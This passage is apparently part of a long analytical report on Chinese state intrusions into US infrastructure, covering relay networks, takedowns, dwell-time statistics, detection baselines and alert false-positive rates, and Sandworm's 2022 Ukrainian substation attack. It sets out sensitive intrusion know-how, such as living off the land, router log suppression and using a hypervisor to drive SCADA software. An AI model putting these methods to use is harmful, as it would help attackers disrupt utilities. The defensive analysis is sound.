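Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the company that makes one of the five products, provides partial support. Talos studied a group it calls UAT-11473, which exploited the Cisco flaw and installed custom malware to keep its access and extract encryption keys. Zorz quotes Talos's finding that the group's infrastructure "overlaps considerably" with Silent Train, and *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon’s ‘Silent Train’ Network* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the same link. The overlap doesn't prove that a single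 group was responsible, because it could instead reflect a contractor that supplied the relays to several groups.

Horka's *Lilac Typhoon Aboard the Indigo Train* describes another Chinese state group that works this way. The group moved from a conventional network of hacked routers to chains that are hard to track and use no malware.

### The suppliers behind the relays

The April 2026 warning from NCSC and its partners covered relay networks in general. The agencies believe that most China-linked groups now use these networks, that many exist, and that several groups may share one. The groups used to obtain their own servers but now increasingly rely on networks that someone else builds and maintains. NCSC cites evidence that Chinese information security companies do this work. One of them, Integrity Technology Group, ran a network that researchers call Raptor Train, which infected more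 than 200,000 devices. Another state group, Flax Typhoon, used it for espionage.

When groups share a network, it is harder to work out who is responsible for an intrusion. An address that used to point to one group may now point to any of the network's customers, and some networks also carry the traffic of people browsing the internet as usual.

The best-documented supplier is QTFY, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to a Nanjing company founded in 2018. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, describes how the group's products fit together. The agencies list units of China's Ministry of State Security among the company's business relationships, but not Volt Typhoon.

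QScan finds targets by distributing scanning jobs among rented servers outside China, and it has a library of more than 200 ready-made attacks. On one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. The results go into a database that covers nearly a decade. When a new flaw becomes public, QTFY can look up who was running the affected product instead of scanning for it, so the targets see nothing at that point.

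The operators use QTRouter to hide where their traffic comes from. Lumen, which tracked the system for about a year, describes it as a physical router that arrives already set up and lets customers choose among relays. The agencies also use the name for the relay network. Among the relays, they found both hacked devices and addresses from Fastlink, a commercial service of the kind people in mainland China pay for to get around state censorship. Lumen thinks QTFY bought subscriptions because this was easier than hacking and maintaining thousands of devices. Traffic the operators send through Fastlink leaves from the same servers as that of customers streaming video.

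QTFY also breaks into networks itself. In May 2024 it used a flaw in Check Point equipment to take data from more than 300 organizations around the world, and that September it used zero-days in an Ivanti product at three Energy Department laboratories. Its attempts to breach the US Senate in March 2026 and an election system in June failed.

On August 26, 2026, the US government seized the internet domains that QScan and QTRouter used for essential tasks such as logging in. QTFY had written the domain names into both programs, so both stopped working. The Justice Department's announcement listed the Senate, NASA and the Federal Reserve among the victims. Two days later the department changed "victims" to "targets" because it had not claimed in its affidavit that all of them were breached, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*.

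### Do takedowns work?

*China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) counts the seizure as the third US disruption of a Chinese relay system since December 2023, after the KV botnet and Raptor Train. All three came late. The KV botnet had been active for at least 22 months and Raptor Train for more than four years. QTFY had been working for the Chinese government since at least 2018, although it isn't clear how long QScan and QTRouter had existed.

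There is still a good case for takedowns. According to Lumen, the KV cluster, which carried Volt Typhoon's traffic, never fully recovered. Lumen calls a shared supplier a chokepoint because the loss of one network can set back several groups at once. The operators also seem to care about losing these networks. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, they tried to stop the FBI's operation against Raptor Train and failed.

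The main evidence that takedowns have limited effect is that JDY more than doubled in size after the action against its sister cluster. Lumen concluded that removing individual devices or clusters "does not eliminate the underlying capability." The August seizure worked because QTFY had built fixed domain names into its products, but a successor could avoid that weakness, and the relays QTFY rented can be rented again. Uren describes a "discover, disrupt, rebuild, and hack cycle" in which one US success does not mean China has lost the wider contest.

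Silent Train is harder still to disrupt because, as Horka put it, "there isn't one network to take down." Lumen first saw consistent Silent Train activity in November 2023, shortly before the first action against the KV botnet, so Volt Typhoon was already developing a replacement. The group used Silent Train more heavily once the botnet was gone, so the takedown may have sped up the change.

A fair test of a takedown would be whether fewer organizations were broken into afterward, or whether the operators had to spend much more to break into as many. The public accounts mostly give counts of devices, domains and months of activity instead. On that evidence, takedowns look worthwhile against large shared networks, where they give defenders time, and weak against a group that can rebuild its route in two minutes.

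Organizations can take some precautions that don't depend on tracking the relays as they change. NCSC advises them to record what their normal VPN connections look like and to consider whether they would expect any from home broadband. It also recommends requiring a second proof of identity and, for organizations at higher risk, admitting only known addresses or machines that hold the organization's own digital certificate. If a certificate is required, a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in, even from a nearby home connection. A certificate requirement would not stop an operator with a zero-day in a management platform reachable from the internet, so Lumen also advises exposing fewer of those platforms.

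## How long do state intruders stay, and how are they found?

Volt Typhoon appears to have kept its access to some American networks for at least five years. The group had been inside a small Massachusetts utility for about nine months when the FBI called. Yet the median dwell time in incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025 was only 14 days. The figures differ so much mainly because they cover different kinds of intruder.

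### The five-year finding

The five-year figure comes from the February 2024 advisory. CISA and its partners did not say how many victims it applied to or what evidence supported it. "At least" presumably means that investigators dated the oldest trace they found and earlier traces may have disappeared.

The most specific evidence of a long stay comes from a victim whose password database the operators probably stole from three domain controllers over four years. The thefts show that the group kept coming back, but not that it was active in the months between or could have got in on any given day.

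### The Littleton utility

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments supply electricity to two towns northwest of Boston and water to one of them. The utility has no power plants and isn't part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network that moves power between regions. Its general manager, Nick Lawler, couldn't see why the federal government would treat the utility as a priority.

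The Littleton utility learned of the intruders from the FBI and had not found them itself. Lawler told the American Public Power Association that he got a call on a Friday in November 2023 from a man who said he was from the FBI. The caller said Volt Typhoon had broken into about 200 critical infrastructure organizations, including Littleton, and asked him to click on a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler thought it sounded like a scam. He phoned the local FBI office to check but still had doubts until Monday, when FBI and CISA agents came to his office and the activity logs convinced him. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* says the FBI called the assistant general manager, David Ketchen, instead.

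Investigators traced the intrusion back to February 2023, according to The Record, which puts the dwell time before the call at roughly 260 to 290 days, depending on the day in February. The "300 days" in SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* may be rounded or may include some time after the call. The operators stayed in the network after the call because federal officials wanted to watch how they worked, which left it exposed for about another month.

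*Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid*, a case study by Dragos, an OT security company that helped with the response, describes operators moving close to the OT through Windows file sharing and Remote Desktop. The group also used both methods at the water utility that CISA investigated. The operators took no sensitive customer data. A Dragos expert told The Record that they were after operating procedures for the OT and data on the physical layout of the grid.

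They got in through a firewall. Lawler told the American Public Power Association that an outside security provider had not finished installing a patch for it. In Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, he says the firewall had a zero-day flaw. Both could be true if no patch existed in February and the provider was slow to install the one released later. The network behind the firewall was "flat," meaning an administrator's login gave access to all of it. The utility also did not regularly change the passwords for its key systems.

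Littleton had begun putting Dragos' sensors on its OT network a month or two before the FBI's call, but in the public accounts the sensors only confirmed the intrusion. Dragos was still phasing in its service, which included analysts who search customers' networks for intruders, and it skipped the planned schedule once the utility knew it had a problem. The analysts then found the intruders' movements. The case study is partly an advertisement for Dragos' product, but Lawler's account agrees with it about what the sensors contributed.

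### What a median leaves out

The median of 14 days covers every kind of intrusion, including ransomware intrusions, which are short by design because they end in a ransom demand. In 44% of ransomware cases, the attackers themselves told the victim. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a separate median of 122 days for espionage and the same figure for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Volt Typhoon is closer to these cases than to ransomware, and it had been at Littleton for more than twice 122 days when the FBI called.

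Even 122 days is probably too low, because a median can include only the intrusions that somebody found, and the better a group hides, the more of its intrusions are missed. Suppose intruders break into nine networks, and the victims discover five of the intrusions after 3, 9, 14, 40 and 200 days, while the other four intruders are still inside after two years. The median of the five known cases is 14 days, but the median of all nine is 200 days.

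For the same reason, the median can rise when detection improves. If the other four victims in the example found their intruders, the published median would jump from 14 days to 200. The actual increase from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025 is therefore hard to interpret. Mandiant attributes it largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before.

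Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so they lose the early records of longer intrusions. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network, Mandiant found that intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. A victim that discovers such an intrusion on day 393 and has 90 days of logs has lost the record of the first 303 days, including how the intruder got in. It may also be unable to tell what the intruder took. Mandiant warns that the victim might then have to assume the worst and disclose that to customers.

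Published dwell times probably underestimate the true figure more for groups like Volt Typhoon than for groups that install malware, because investigators can sometimes date a malicious file even after the login records have expired.

However, agencies and journalists tend to report the longest cases, which makes stays look longer than they usually are. "At least five years" describes only some of Volt Typhoon's victims. Mandiant's numbers come from its clients, which probably include few small water utilities. The agencies have not published a median for Volt Typhoon's victims, so the group's typical stay is unknown. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the group can keep its access for years and that it went unnoticed in at least one small utility for most of a year.

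### Being inside and being able to return

Dwell time includes days when the intruder did nothing, which may be most of that time for an operator who works mainly with stolen passwords.

Suppose an operator signs in to a network twenty times over five years and stays four hours each time, about the average length of a Silent Train session. The dwell time is five years, but a defender could have caught the operator at work during only 80 of those roughly 43,800 hours, or 0.2% of the time. Many real visits are shorter, since Lumen found that the operators often leave within hours or even minutes.

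Twenty visits in five years averages one every 91 days. A victim that keeps logs for 90 days would have a record of about one visit, and nothing earlier to compare it with. If it kept logs for two years, it would have a record of about eight, and an investigator could see that someone signs in to the same account every few months, looks around and leaves.

An intruder can lose access between visits even if no one discovers the intrusion, because stolen passwords go out of date and the utility may replace its VPN for unrelated reasons. The intruder would find out only on the next attempt to get in. Some of the five-year footholds may have had gaps during which the group could not have returned.

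The distinction matters because defenders can remove intruders' ability to return without finding them first. Regular password changes and physical security keys lock out even unnoticed intruders. Dwell-time statistics leave out these successes because they cover only discovered intrusions.

By contrast, defenders can find a hidden program that keeps running at any time, so the intruders have to put it somewhere that defenders rarely look.

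### Salt Typhoon, BRICKSTORM and Fire Ant

Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese government, broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. Its purpose was espionage, but some of its stays were as long as those of a pre-positioned intruder. Cisco Talos found that it had kept access to one network for more than three years, according to CyberScoop. Talos called living off the land a hallmark of the campaign. The group had valid logins for Cisco equipment, though researchers didn't know how it had obtained them. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* reports that it also uses custom malware and implants (hidden programs) on routers.

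T-Mobile's own staff found Salt Typhoon in 2024 when, after months of searching for suspicious activity, they identified a compromised system in a data center in Bellevue, Washington. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went there and cut the system's cable. T-Mobile says the intruders came in over another telecom provider's connection and impersonated a trusted router at the edge of its network, but were stopped before they reached customers' calls or messages. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) cautions that T-Mobile has not published enough technical detail for outsiders to check this. Even so, the case shows that a well-staffed defender can find a state group without a tip from the government, although it took months.

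The intruders who use BRICKSTORM depend more on custom malware. They install it on network appliances, which generally can't run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. EDR records what programs do and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The appliances also have little storage, so investigators find few traces on them. Mandiant reports that such malware routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. In its summary, Mandiant discusses BRICKSTORM together with espionage groups but does not name a state behind it.

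The security company Sygnia uses the name Fire Ant for another espionage group linked to China. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026) describes Sygnia's investigation of malware that the group wrote specifically for one of Cisco's router operating systems. The malware kept most of the router's log messages from leaving the device and altered what administrators saw when they inspected it. Meanwhile, the group copied traffic passing through the routers and collected logins from a server that checks network administrators' identities.

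Sygnia's investigation began with a tunnel, a link that carries one stream of traffic inside another. The tunnel was running on a router whose settings and change history did not show who had created it. Investigators followed it to an old Linux server, which the group Fire Ant was using to probe connected networks, including critical infrastructure. They saw scans and attempted connections but did not confirm any break-ins to those networks. Sygnia did not establish how the group first reached the router, and the published account does not include how long the group was inside before it was found.

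Fire Ant closely resembles a group that Mandiant calls UNC3886, although Sygnia does not say they are the same. Mandiant has found no technical overlap between UNC3886 and either Salt Typhoon or Volt Typhoon. Several Chinese groups therefore seem to have separately found different ways to stay in networks for a long time without being noticed.

Detection fails for different reasons in these two cases. When Volt Typhoon uses Windows' own programs on an ordinary server, security software may record everything without flagging it, because the programs are legitimate. Fire Ant's malware would alarm anyone who examined it, but hardly anyone examines the inside of a router. More security software on office computers would therefore do little to expose Fire Ant, just as better monitoring of routers would do little to expose Volt Typhoon's activity on servers. Intruders can also combine the two approaches.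 Mandiant notes that groups with dwell times of more than a year often prefer legitimate logins to custom malware and use built-in tools on unmanaged edge devices.

### Making an intruder stand out

CISA and its allied partners published a guide to living off the land alongside the February 2024 advisory. It begins by advising organizations to log activity in detail and copy the logs to a separate system where nobody can alter them. That system can also keep logs for longer, because many network devices have so little storage that they soon overwrite their own.

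Default logging settings rarely record enough detail to identify an intruder. A log may show that someone started an administrator's tool but not what they told it to do, which is often the only difference between maintenance and an intrusion. Some manufacturers charge extra for detailed logs, so organizations that don't pay may be unable to detect certain attacks.

An intruder who controls a router can also control which logs it sends to a central server, a weakness that Fire Ant exploited. Mandiant recommends an alert for any device whose logs stop unexpectedly. Defenders can also check a router against outside evidence, such as neighboring equipment's records of its traffic.

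With good logs, an organization can build a baseline of normal activity. The agencies suggest recording which tools administrators use, which commands they run, when they work and which machines they connect to. The order of events can matter too. Windows starts programs in a predictable order when someone signs in, and the same programs in a different order later in the day might be worth investigating. Automated accounts should be the easiest to describe, since a backup system, for example, ought to run at set times between known machines.

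Security teams often work apart from the people who run the computers, so they may see an odd sign-in without knowing that a colleague was replacing a server that night. The agencies found that in large organizations an investigation can take several months, during which the intruder gains more access.

A baseline can also treat an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder arrived before recording began. An organization that started recording normal behavior in 2024, for example, could have included Volt Typhoon's sign-ins. Rare sign-ins would have little effect on the baseline, though, and asking administrators to confirm which activity was their own could expose the intruder's.

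Software can compare new activity with the baseline and raise behavioral alerts. The simplest alerts follow a rule such as "warn us if the backup account signs in to a laptop." More elaborate systems profile each user and machine and combine small oddities from several logs. An unfamiliar VPN address, a first connection to a file server and a large compressed archive might each look routine, but together on one account they would justify a phone call to its owner.

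Restricting administrator rights may help more than any of this, because it narrows what counts as normal. CISA and its partners recommend choosing a small set of administrative tools, logging their use closely, and blocking or flagging the rest. They also advise that domain administrators' accounts should sign in only to domain controllers. Under that rule, a sign-in anywhere else, such as a file server, is a violation, and defenders don't have to judge whether it was legitimate.

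At the water utility described in the advisory, only one of the four servers the operators reached was a domain controller. If they were using a domain administrator's account, enforcing the rule would have blocked or flagged them at the other three.

Such rules are inconvenient for administrators, which helps explain why many organizations don't have them. CISA's red teams often find that even ordinary users can run powerful built-in tools, and that organizations make very broad exceptions for a popular remote-control tool because administrators use it every day. The agencies concede that no set of measures will reliably prevent or detect living off the land. Their advice is based on break-ins they investigated, red-team exercises and discussions with industry, so it reflects what went wrong at real organizations but doesn't include estimates of how much sooner each change would reveal an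 intruder.

### Why most alerts are false

Hostile actions are so rare that even an accurate alarm will mostly flag legitimate ones. In an invented example, a utility's staff and automated systems use administrative tools 10,000 times a day, and an intruder visits once every 91 days and uses the same tools 20 times. The utility's software flags 90% of hostile uses and 1% of legitimate ones. Over 91 days, it would raise about 9,100 false alarms and 18 correct ones.

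Over 91 days, the software produces 18 true alerts and 9,100 false ones, so about one alert in 500 is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each, the work takes about 1,520 hours, enough to occupy three people full time.

The second column of the table shows the same utility after it has restricted its tools and adjusted its alerts. Stricter alerts usually miss more hostile uses, so the example assumes that the software now catches only half of them.

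| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate uses per day | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of legitimate uses flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| False alerts in 91 days | 9,100 | 182 |
| Share of 20 hostile uses flagged | 90% | 50% |
| True alerts in 91 days | 18 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.2% | 5% |
| Time to check every alert | 1,520 hours | 32 hours |

The second system catches fewer hostile actions but is far more likely to expose the intruder, because one analyst could check all its alerts in less than a week per quarter. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms, and the same is true in tests of whether defenders notice an AI agent.

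The example treats each alert separately, which makes the defender's task look harder than it has to be. The intruder's alerts would all come within a few hours, perhaps from a single account. An analyst who groups alerts by account and day might see that one administrator had ten in a day and nobody else had more than two.

The example also assumes that the utility knows which activity to exclude, such as its own vulnerability scans. In some organizations that CISA's red teams tested, nobody had adjusted the detection tools, and analysts faced more alerts than they could handle.

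### Small utilities and outside help

Few small utilities have anyone to do this work. In Juneau, Alaska, three people manage water production for a city with a significant US military presence and 1.7 million cruise passengers a year. WaterISAC's *How a Three-Person Team Closed OT Visibility Gaps at Juneau’s Water Utility* (2026) describes a control network that had grown over decades until about 50 remote sites were communicating in ways nobody had written down, though two or three veteran operators knew how it worked. The illustrative utility above would have needed three people just to read its alerts, as many as Juneau has to manage its water production.

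Littleton had similar difficulties. Dragos lists poor visibility of the OT network, no OT security specialists, more security advisories than the staff could handle, and office and control traffic on the same network. Afterward Littleton rebuilt its network with CISA's help, because its staff could not have done so alone. Boston 25 News puts the cost at more than $50,000.

Once a utility has mapped which machines normally communicate, an unexpected connection is easier to spot on a small control network than among the thousands of laptops in a large company. The control network has relatively few machines, and most of them communicate with the same partners every day. A Littleton engineer said that simply seeing which addresses should and shouldn't be communicating was "huge." Paying for the map and finding someone to look at it are difficult. The program that brought the sensors to Littleton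 has awarded over $14 million to 32 utilities, or about $440,000 each on average.

Rob Lee, Dragos' chief executive, doubts that most water utilities will ever get that far. In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, he says that several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but that "we will never find" some compromised sites in the US and other NATO countries. Lee sells the services that such utilities lack, so he has an interest in the warning. But his prediction fits the Littleton case, where the utility needed a call from the FBI even though it had sensors in place and was better prepared than many.

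Outside organizations discover a large share of intrusions. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim found the first evidence itself 52% of the time, an outside organization reported it 34% of the time, and the attacker announced it in the remaining 14%. Pre-positioned intruders have no reason to announce themselves, so the more relevant figure excludes that 14%, which raises the outside share to about 40%. The share is probably higher among small utilities, which seldom hire Mandiant and have fewer people looking for intruders.

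An outside investigator can see patterns across victims that no single victim can see. Littleton had only its own records, in which the intruders looked like employees. The FBI knew of about 200 victims, and Lumen has notified hundreds that it found by watching the relays. The FBI has not explained publicly how it identified Littleton, but the length of its victim list suggests that it had evidence from the group's own infrastructure or from other victims.

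The recipient of an outside warning also has to believe it. Lawler was right to distrust a stranger who asked him to click on a link, and the utility took most of a week to verify that the agents were genuine. He now advises other managers to get to know their regional FBI office before they need its help.

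## What is the access for, and could it be turned into a disruption?

US agencies believe that Volt Typhoon is preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis. No public account describes the group switching anything off, and its orders are secret, so analysts infer its purpose from which organizations it breaks into and what it does inside their networks. They disagree about how much of the activity is spying and about whether China wants the United States to know about the access.

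### The case for planned disruption

In CISA's *People's Republic of China Cyber Threat*, the agencies conclude that neither the operators' targets nor their behavior fit traditional espionage. A spy would learn little from a utility as small as Littleton's. At the water utility that CISA investigated, the operators took equipment diagrams and looked for a route to the pumps and wells, which a saboteur needs but an intelligence analyst mostly doesn't.

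In the February 2024 advisory, CISA and the other US agencies say with "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon is in office networks so that it can move on to OT and disrupt it. They say only that they are "concerned about the potential" for China to use this access in a crisis or war. Canada's agency, which also signed the advisory, rates the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure as probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, but expects that a disruption in the United States would affect Canada too (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2024).

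The victims' locations also suggest a military purpose, because Guam and the three states that Lumen saw targeted most (California, Texas and Hawaii) all have major bases. Hawaii is stronger evidence than the other two because it has only about 0.4% of the US population. California and Texas are weak evidence because they are the most populous states and would come near the top of almost any list of American victims.

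An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, suggests that China might use a disruption to slow the movement of American forces or put pressure on the US government. The first aim would explain break-ins at ports, railways and communications companies near Pacific bases, but not the one in Littleton, Massachusetts, on the other side of the country. A blackout in that small town would do more to frighten the public than to slow American forces, although the intruders may also have broken in simply because the firewall was vulnerable.

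Several research institutes accept the agencies' reading. *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, from the British defense institute RUSI, describes China's move from spying to preparing disruption as the biggest change in the cyber threat in well over a decade. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the campaign to military operators. If so, preparation for war is a more likely explanation, but the 2024 advisory calls the group only "state-sponsored." These institutes presumably rely heavily on the agencies' findings, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

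### Espionage, or both

Bamber and Shelley call the same activity a long-running espionage campaign and classify it partly as data theft, but also report the assessment that it is pre-positioning. Lumen's lead researcher, Mike Horka, told the journalist Kim Zetter that he had seen the operators take documents about military operations and network structure, along with logins for long-term access. He thinks the purpose is "a combination of the two."

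Many of the victims Lumen warned would be useful targets for ordinary espionage. They include organizations involved in geospatial intelligence (drawn from maps and satellite images) and in sensitive military and police communications. CISA and its partners mainly described break-ins at infrastructure operators, so the two accounts may differ because they cover different victims.

The agencies ruled out only "traditional" espionage, so the intruders could still have been spying in support of sabotage. Horka's mixed explanation best fits the whole range of victims. But espionage alone is hard to believe for the small water and power utilities, because they have few secrets that a foreign government would want for any purpose other than sabotage.

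### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China has publicly denied responsibility. In three reports in 2024, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center blamed a ransomware group called Dark Power and accused US agencies of inventing a Chinese state campaign so that Congress would give them money. It also accused the United States of planting false clues in its own hacking operations to incriminate other countries.

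The ransomware explanation fits the evidence badly, because the intruders spent months at Littleton without demanding a ransom. The accusation about money is slightly more plausible, since agencies and security companies do benefit when people fear Chinese hackers, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't explain the activity in Littleton's logs. China's denials are stronger on who was responsible, because the agencies have published far more about how the intrusions worked than about how they traced them to the Chinese state.

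The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 linked years of intrusions at US ports, water utilities, airports and other targets to growing American support for Taiwan. This startled the Americans there, according to the summary of the Journal's account in the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. They were members of the outgoing Biden administration and were used to hearing their Chinese counterparts blame criminals.

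The officials' remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous," according to the passage in Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, and most of the American delegation, but apparently not all of it, took them as a tacit admission. The many outlets that carried the story all repeat the Journal, which relied on unnamed sources. The report is moderately good evidence that the Chinese state was responsible for the campaign, but weaker evidence of its purpose, because the United States had already exposed the campaign and the officials may have been making use of it.

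President Trump has since treated such hacking as something both countries do. In *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, quotes Trump describing a conversation with Xi Jinping in May 2026: "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about." Segal thinks such remarks undermine American attempts to deter China. They also make it harder to treat preparation as proof that a government has decided to attack, since it may only want the option of disrupting a rival.

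### Access as a threat

SecurityWeek reports that American officials left Geneva believing China meant the intrusions to scare the United States out of a conflict over Taiwan. On this reading, the access is useful even if China never disrupts anything, as long as Washington knows about it.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the security company SentinelOne's argument that Chinese strategists expect attacks on civilian infrastructure to persuade the American public and its leaders to stay out of a war. These strategists regard nuclear, space and cyber capabilities as deterrents, and cyber as the cheapest, with the fewest drawbacks. Such attacks might instead anger the public and draw it into the war. Dakota Cary, a SentinelOne adviser, told the Lawfare podcast that it is very hard to say when in an escalating conflict China would attack American civilian infrastructure.

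A stolen password is harder to use as a deterrent than a nuclear missile, which the other side knows about and can't easily remove. Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, points out in Lawfare that hackers have to hide their access at least until they use it, because a victim who finds it can cancel the logins and fix the flaws. China could get around this by making a threat without naming the victims. The United States knows of hundreds of break-ins but not how many it has missed, so the threat could remain credible even after defenders closed the access they knew about.

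Volt Typhoon's operators delete logs and use each chain of relays only once, which suggests that they wanted to stay hidden. So deterrence is more likely a use that China found for the access after its exposure in 2023 than the original reason for seeking it.

### From an office network to a pump

An intruder who controls a water utility's office network can delete files and disrupt billing, but may not be able to stop the water supply. The control systems may be on a separate network behind a firewall. After getting through, the intruder has to work out which controller runs which pump, what commands it accepts, and which automatic protections would override them. If the pump stops, the town may have hours of water in its tanks, and staff may be able to restart the pump by hand. To cause a lasting disruption, the intruder would have to overcome all these obstacles and keep staff from restoring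 service.

Some disruptions, however, don't require access to operational technology (OT), such as the systems that control pumps and circuit breakers. For a communications company, the computer network is the service. Volt Typhoon has broken into platforms that manage the connections between an organization's sites, and could presumably use them to cut those connections. Microsoft's original concern was about communications between the United States and Asia, where the gap between IT and OT access matters least.

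Recent attacks linked to Iran suggest that hackers can cause small disruptions without years of preparation. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren and Segal, 2026) describes attacks on industrial controllers at water and wastewater utilities, which at least 12 US states reported in July 2026. Operators in several states reportedly lost the ability to monitor and control their systems, and water pressure fell. The following month, The Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. These failures were serious but local, and long preparation would be more useful for disrupting many places at a chosen moment.

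### Sandworm's attack on a Ukrainian substation

Sandworm, a hacking group in Russia's military intelligence service, caused a power outage using the victim's own control software. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the attack, which Mandiant investigated.

| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
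| June or earlier | Sandworm entered the office network and put a web shell on a server that faced the internet |
| About a month later | It installed a relay program disguised as a legitimate service |
| Up to three months before the outage | It gained access to the SCADA system that controlled the substations |
| September 23 | Date on a script that it later used in the attack |
| October 10 | It sent commands to the substations, and the power went out |
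| October 12 | It erased data on computers in the office network |

The control software, MicroSCADA, was running on a virtual machine. Sandworm took over the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, and used it to insert a virtual disc into that machine, which opened the disc automatically. A script on the disc started a utility that came with MicroSCADA and gave it a list of commands. MicroSCADA then passed the commands to the substations, as it would have for an engineer. Mandiant could not recover the commands but believes they opened circuit breakers.

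This was living off the land in OT. Sandworm did not need to write a program to communicate with the substation equipment, because MicroSCADA already did that. Its 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid involved several kinds of sabotage, such as disabling backup power and wiping control computers, but in 2022 it did little in the OT beyond sending commands. Proska and colleagues estimate that it may have developed the OT part of the attack in as little as two months.

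The victim's old version of MicroSCADA helped Sandworm because it allowed access to its command interface by default, whereas versions since 2014 have it switched off. But Sandworm's position was not unusual. At the American water utility, Volt Typhoon reached a server that manages virtual machines and was next to the OT. Sandworm started from the same type of system, though the utility may not have run its control software on those virtual machines.

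The timing of the outage looks deliberate. The script was ready 17 days before Sandworm used it, and the outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city. Mandiant did not have enough evidence to say that Russia had coordinated the outage with the strikes. If Sandworm was waiting for the strikes, it was pre-positioned for a few weeks.

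Sandworm also left evidence behind. When it erased office computers two days after the attack, it did not wipe the control system or its hypervisor, which would have destroyed more evidence. Proska and colleagues suggest that separate people or teams may not have coordinated. The group had this trouble with a single victim, even though it had been attacking Ukraine's grid since 2015. Mandiant has not published how many people lost power or for how long, so the case is better evidence that intruders can get from an office network to the breakers than that they can do great damage there.

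### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer doubts that hacking can achieve much when it matters most. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argues that operations relying on secrecy and on the victim's own systems face a trade-off between three things:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect.
- Intensity depends on how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it affects.
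- Control means control over the hacked system and over what happens when the hackers manipulate it.

Hackers who want more speed, scale or control usually have to accept less of the other two. If they hurry, they have less time to study the system, so they make more mistakes and are easier to discover. If they attack more systems, more victims might notice. To control the effect precisely, they have to spend longer on preparation or choose fewer and easier targets. Maschmeyer thinks they can maximize at most two of the three.

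Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, combined intensity and control but took five years to develop. It then spread far beyond its target, which is how a Belarusian antivirus company found it. Maschmeyer concludes that such slow operations are mostly useless in an urgent crisis, and that victims will probably discover them too early.

He tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine, four of which investigators attribute to Sandworm. He chose that conflict because the constraints should have been weakest there. Russian hackers knew the language, much of Ukraine's industry used Russian technology, and Sandworm had years to practice. He found that the trade-off still limited the operations. The 2022 outage, which came after his article, seems to fit the theory, since Sandworm prepared it fairly quickly and aimed it at one organization's substations.

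Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several factors in judging cyber operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation that relies on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. The goals in a war over Taiwan would be about as important and urgent as any.

### Does long preparation avoid the trade-off?

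Pre-positioning lets operators do the slow work before a crisis. An operation that begins with a break-in and causes a blackout five years later is extremely slow by Maschmeyer's definition. But a commander in a crisis cares about the time between the order and the blackout, which could be hours if the operators already have the passwords, the diagrams and a way into the control system.

This works only if the access survives. Suppose a group has access to 100 utilities and each year loses a fifth of what remains, because defenders find the access or the utility changes its equipment or passwords. After five years it would have access to about 33. To have 100 ready by then, it would need to start with about 305. Return visits can make up for some of the losses. But the losses may come all at once, since a single investigation can expose many victims, as the FBI's list of about 200 suggests.

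The operators also can't easily test the final step. They could practice on their own similar equipment, but opening a real breaker would reveal them. The utility may also replace a controller or rearrange its network, so a command that would have worked two years ago might now do nothing. Attacking many utilities at once makes these problems worse, because each has different equipment and the first outages would warn the other utilities to disconnect.

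Organization can cause delay too. Another article in War on the Rocks applies Maschmeyer's trade-off to US Cyber Command. It argues that the command favors control and intensity over speed, and often spends weeks or months on operations that could contribute within hours in a crisis. The article attributes this more to habits inherited from intelligence work than to the technology. If that is right, better training and faster decisions could remove some of the delay, in China as well as in the United States.

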